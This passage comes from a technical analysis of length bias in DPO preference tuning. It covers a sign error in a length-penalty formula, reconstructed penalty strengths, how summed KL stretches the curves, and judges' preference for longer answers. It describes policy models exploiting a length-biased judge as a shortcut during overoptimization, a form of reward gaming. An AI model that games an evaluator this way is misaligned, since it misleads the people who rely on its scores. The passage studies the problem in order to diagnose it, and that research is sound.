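The paper's printed formula subtracts the length term α(|y_w| − |y_l|), but the term should be added. Code that copied the minus sign would reward longer answers. The plus sign matches the paper's explanation, which says the loss gives more weight to pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, and the measured answers did become shorter. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, repeats the minus sign. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which applies the method over several rounds of training, uses the plus sign.

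Suppose a pair has βρ = 0.5 and its preferred answer is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one. With α = 0.05, the length term adds 1, which lowers the pair's weight in the gradient from σ(−0.5) = 0.38 to σ(−1.5) = 0.18. If the preferred answer were 20 tokens shorter, the term would subtract 1 and raise the weight to 0.62. Both pairs still contribute to the gradient, but the second has more than three times the weight of the first.

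The same derivation works for IPO and SLiC if the new margin replaces βρ in their losses. Park and colleagues tested only DPO and warn that other direct alignment algorithms may behave differently.

### How strong was the penalty?

The values of α in the paper vary between passages, sometimes by a factor of ten. One way to judge them is to ask how far a typical difference in length would shift the quantity inside σ. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of about 19 tokens on TL;DR and 104 on dialogue:

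| Result in the paper | Dataset | α | Shift from a typical length difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length histograms | Dialogue | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Length histograms | TL;DR | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Win rate against length | Dialogue | 0.005, 0.01 | 0.5, 1.0 |
| Win rate against length | TL;DR | 0.2, 0.5 | 3.9, 9.7 |
| Progress within an epoch | Dialogue | 0.1 | 10.4 |

A shift of 10 would give almost no weight to many pairs with a longer preferred answer, and it would be an odd choice for one experiment when the others used a shift of 1. The win-rate comparison reuses the answers behind the histograms, where α was 0.05 on TL;DR. The printed values of 0.2 and 0.5 are therefore probably ten times too large, and the within-epoch run may have used 0.01. The β = 0.01 in the main comparison should probably be 0.1, since 0.01 isn't among the three values the team trained.

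With the penalty, average lengths came much closer to the supervised model's but stayed slightly above them. The earlier calculation implies more shortening. A penalty of 0.0145 per token should already cancel the length preference in the TL;DR labels, and 0.05 should push summaries well below their original length. The difference could come from incomplete training, or from other qualities that people liked and that take more words.

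With the penalty, GPT-4 win rates at a given β rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, similar win rates with shorter answers suggest that the answers improved in other respects.

Penalised models with small β wrote answers about as long as those from models trained at β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on TL;DR. If these are percentage points, the differences are three to five times the standard error for two samples of 256. The extra drift at small β therefore improved the judge's ratings by more than longer answers can explain, at least on the rising side of the curve.

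### Does the penalty remove the peak?

On dialogue, Park and colleagues found that quality did fall because answers grew longer, within one epoch at β = 0.1. They compared a standard DPO run with a penalised one at evenly spaced checkpoints. In the first 10% of the epoch, the standard model's answers grew to almost twice the length of the supervised model's, and its win rate peaked. Its length and KL then kept rising, but its win rate improved no further. The penalised model's answers hardly lengthened, its KL rose slowly, and its win rate improved throughout the epoch.

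They suggest that a model trained with standard DPO quickly learns to write long answers, which a length-biased judge rewards, and learns little else, and that without this shortcut the model spends the epoch learning harder features of the preferences.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the penalty again on summarisation and got a different result. They trained Pythia 2.8B at several values of β, with and without the penalty, and plotted win rate against KL. The penalty shifted the curve, but win rates still rose and then fell. They write in the caption that the penalty "might even exacerbate" overoptimization. Park and Rafailov worked on both papers, and in the later one they and their colleagues argue that length is only one of the features DPO can exploit.

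In the same experiment, the penalised models had higher win rates after correction for length, but did worse than standard ones in the "lower KL constraint region". If that phrase means low KL, the penalty lowered quality early in the curve, where longer summaries may have helped. If it means a weak constraint, the penalty made the decline worse. The first reading is more natural here, but the caption to the within-epoch curves uses almost the same words for a small β, which means a weak constraint.

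The two papers differ in several ways that could account for the disagreement:

- Dialogue leaves more room for length to matter. Preferred replies have a standard deviation of 74 tokens, compared with 14 for preferred summaries.
- The dialogue result comes from one penalised run at β = 0.1. The summarisation result comes from a sweep, which included more drift.
- The penalised dialogue model drifted slowly and was still improving at the end of the epoch. It may not have reached its peak yet.
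- The dialogue penalty may have been ten times stronger than in the same paper's other runs, and the later paper doesn't give its α.
- The judges were different versions of GPT-4.

The third difference seems the most important. A penalty that slows the drift would delay a peak, and a plot of one epoch can't show whether the peak is delayed or missing. A longer penalised run, or the same run at β = 0.01, would have tested this directly.

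Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on TL;DR, and length-penalised DPO was among the remedies that failed to prevent the decline at β = 0.01. Two separate experiments therefore show that the penalty doesn't remove the hump on summarisation. The evidence that it removes the early peak on dialogue comes from a single run.

### KL counts every token

Length can also distort the horizontal axis of the curves. The KL divergence of an answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so a longer answer has a larger KL even if the drift per token hasn't changed. At 0.2 nats per token, doubling an answer from 40 to 80 tokens raises its KL from 8 to 16 nats, which moves the policy from d = 2.8 to d = 4.0 on the square-root axis.

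Two policies at the same d may therefore have changed in different ways. A KL of 16 nats could come from 80-token summaries with 0.2 nats of drift per token, or from 40-token summaries with 0.4. The first policy has changed mainly in length, while the second differs more from the reference model at each token. Plotting KL per token alongside total KL would distinguish the two cases, but the main curves show only the total.

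Runaway answers would distort the average further. At 0.2 nats per token, a 512-token answer contributes 102 nats. If 8% of answers hit that limit and the rest stayed at 38 tokens, the runaway answers would account for more than half of the total KL. A small minority of broken outputs could then shift a curve to the right and lower it at the same time.

Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL and length. Total KL is length multiplied by drift per token, and β and α together can change the two separately. For example, the penalised models at small β wrote answers about as long as those at β = 0.5, but had higher KL because they had drifted further per token.

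The way the team calculated KL may also have weakened the correlation. A caption describes KL as the average reward over the 256 samples, and the implicit reward includes a factor of β. If the plotted values kept that factor, they would understate KL at β = 0.05 by a factor of ten relative to β = 0.5. The longest answers came from the smallest β, so the understatement would hide part of the link between length and KL. The equal-length comparison would still hold, because the models with small β had higher KL values even with the understatement.

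Summing over tokens therefore doesn't create the hump. It can stretch the curve horizontally and move its peak to a larger d, but it doesn't lower win rates. It does make the fitted coefficients harder to apply to another task. For example, a peak at d = 5 corresponds to 0.6 nats per token on 40-token summaries but 0.06 on 400-token replies.

### Which way do judges lean?

Most evidence suggests that judges favour longer answers. Park and colleagues cite earlier comparisons of 13-billion-parameter models against an older OpenAI model, in which win rate and the average number of unique tokens had a correlation of 0.96. Some of that correlation may arise because better models have more to say, rather than from bias. Trained reward models also favour length. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues single out length as a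 particularly significant source of error in these models.

A judge biased toward long answers would make the hump look shallower. Suppose a fair judge would give a policy 55% at the peak and 45% further out, where its answers are twice as long. If a biased judge added five points for the doubled length, the measured decline would be five points instead of ten. The bias could also move the apparent peak to a larger d. Length alone could produce the decline only if the judge penalized long answers. That is possible for summaries, where brevity is part of the task, but much less plausible for open-ended conversation.

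The judge's preference for longer answers could also create a false peak early in training, if answers lengthened quickly and then leveled off. On the dialogue data, the win rate did jump and then stop improving, but the answers kept getting longer after the first 10% of the epoch. A constant preference for length should have kept pushing the win rate up, so either the preference has a limit or something else was getting worse at the same time.

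Nguyen and colleagues report the clearest case of two judges disagreeing about the penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for one epoch at β = 0.05, on Anthropic's conversations for the first two rows below and on UltraFeedback for the others:

| Measure | DPO | Length-penalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, trained reward model | 81.8% | 83.9% |
| Win rate, GPT-4o mini | 71.1% | 58.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 5.8% | 3.7% |
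| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 5.39 | 5.24 |

The penalty gained two points with the reward model and lost 13 with GPT-4o mini, which the paper's table calls GPT-4. The standard deviations across three seeds were at most 1.0 point, so training noise probably doesn't explain the 13-point loss.

GPT-4o mini may have rated the penalised replies lower because of a bias towards long answers. The replies may also have been too short to be helpful, in which case the lower ratings were correct and the reward model missed a real loss in quality. The paper gives neither α nor the lengths of the answers, so both explanations remain possible. The AlpacaEval result doesn't settle the question, because the paper cites the length-controlled version of that benchmark but labels the scores as plain win rates.

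This result also conflicts with the earlier dialogue experiment, in which the penalty slightly improved GPT-4 win rates. The two experiments used different models and judges, and perhaps different penalty strengths. A length penalty can evidently lower a judged win rate or do it no harm, depending on the penalty's strength and the judge.

One could answer much of this question with existing data from the Pythia sweep. Rafailov and colleagues report measuring length on the same 256 prompts as win rate and KL. One could model each verdict as a function of the policy's d and the length difference between the two summaries, then check whether the decline with d remains. This would show how much of the decline is associated with length, but it would not distinguish a judge's bias toward longer answers from useful detail in them.

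### Newer models and length-controlled scores

DPO doesn't always make answers longer. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) gives answer lengths next to win rates on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, for two starting models. One had only supervised fine-tuning and the other was a finished instruction-following model. Selected results are:

| Method | From supervised model: win rate | Tokens | From instruct model: win rate | Tokens |
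|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9% | 1,254 | 37.6% | 580 |
| DPO | 38.5% | 921 | 54.0% | 533 |
| Length-penalised DPO | 28.7% | 731 | 55.0% | 524 |
| IPO | 34.6% | 675 | 50.5% | 546 |
| SLiC-HF | 13.1% | 556 | 42.8% | 575 |

Starting from the supervised model, DPO shortened the average answer by 27% and nearly quadrupled the win rate. Starting from the instruct model, it shortened answers by 8% and raised the win rate by 16 points. So whether answers double in length, as they did with Pythia, depends on the starting model and the data, since a model that already writes 1,254-token answers has plenty of room to shorten them.

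The penalty's effect varied just as much. It lowered the win rate by ten points when training started from the supervised model, but raised it by one point from the instruct model, where it shortened answers by only nine tokens. With the supervised start, IPO's answers were shorter than the penalised DPO answers but scored six points higher, so length alone doesn't determine these scores. The table has one result for each method and no sweep over drift, so it can't show whether shorter answers would prevent a decline.

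Dividing the log-ratio by the number of tokens is an alternative to a penalty. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a DPO loss that does this, on the grounds that the summed version lets differences in length be mistaken for differences in quality. The loss uses β = 5, far above the usual values, but the division offsets this. The effect is the same as ordinary DPO at β = 0.125 for two 40-token answers and at β = 0.01 for two 500-token answers. Regularization therefore gets weaker as answers get longer, which matters if small β leads to overoptimization.

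Another check is to use a test on which long answers can't help. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) applies DPO to a model that both interprets and generates images. Training on preferences about image understanding raised the model's score for describing images and also made its responses significantly longer. Individual scores had a correlation of 0.50 with length, so length accounts for about a quarter of their variance. But the same model also had the highest accuracy, 83.4%, on questions with short answers, so some of the improvement was real. Nobody has published an equivalent test at increasing levels of drift, which would show whether short answers get worse too.

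The nearest substitute is the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, which estimates how often a judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the answers they are compared with. Gorbatovski and colleagues used it, alongside ArenaHard, in the sweeps where the smallest β was never the best. Kruzhilov used it for the two UltraFeedback runs in which the policy that drifted further scored 14 points lower. Two runs are too few to show a curve, but a gap that large after length control is hard to attribute to the judge's preferences about length.
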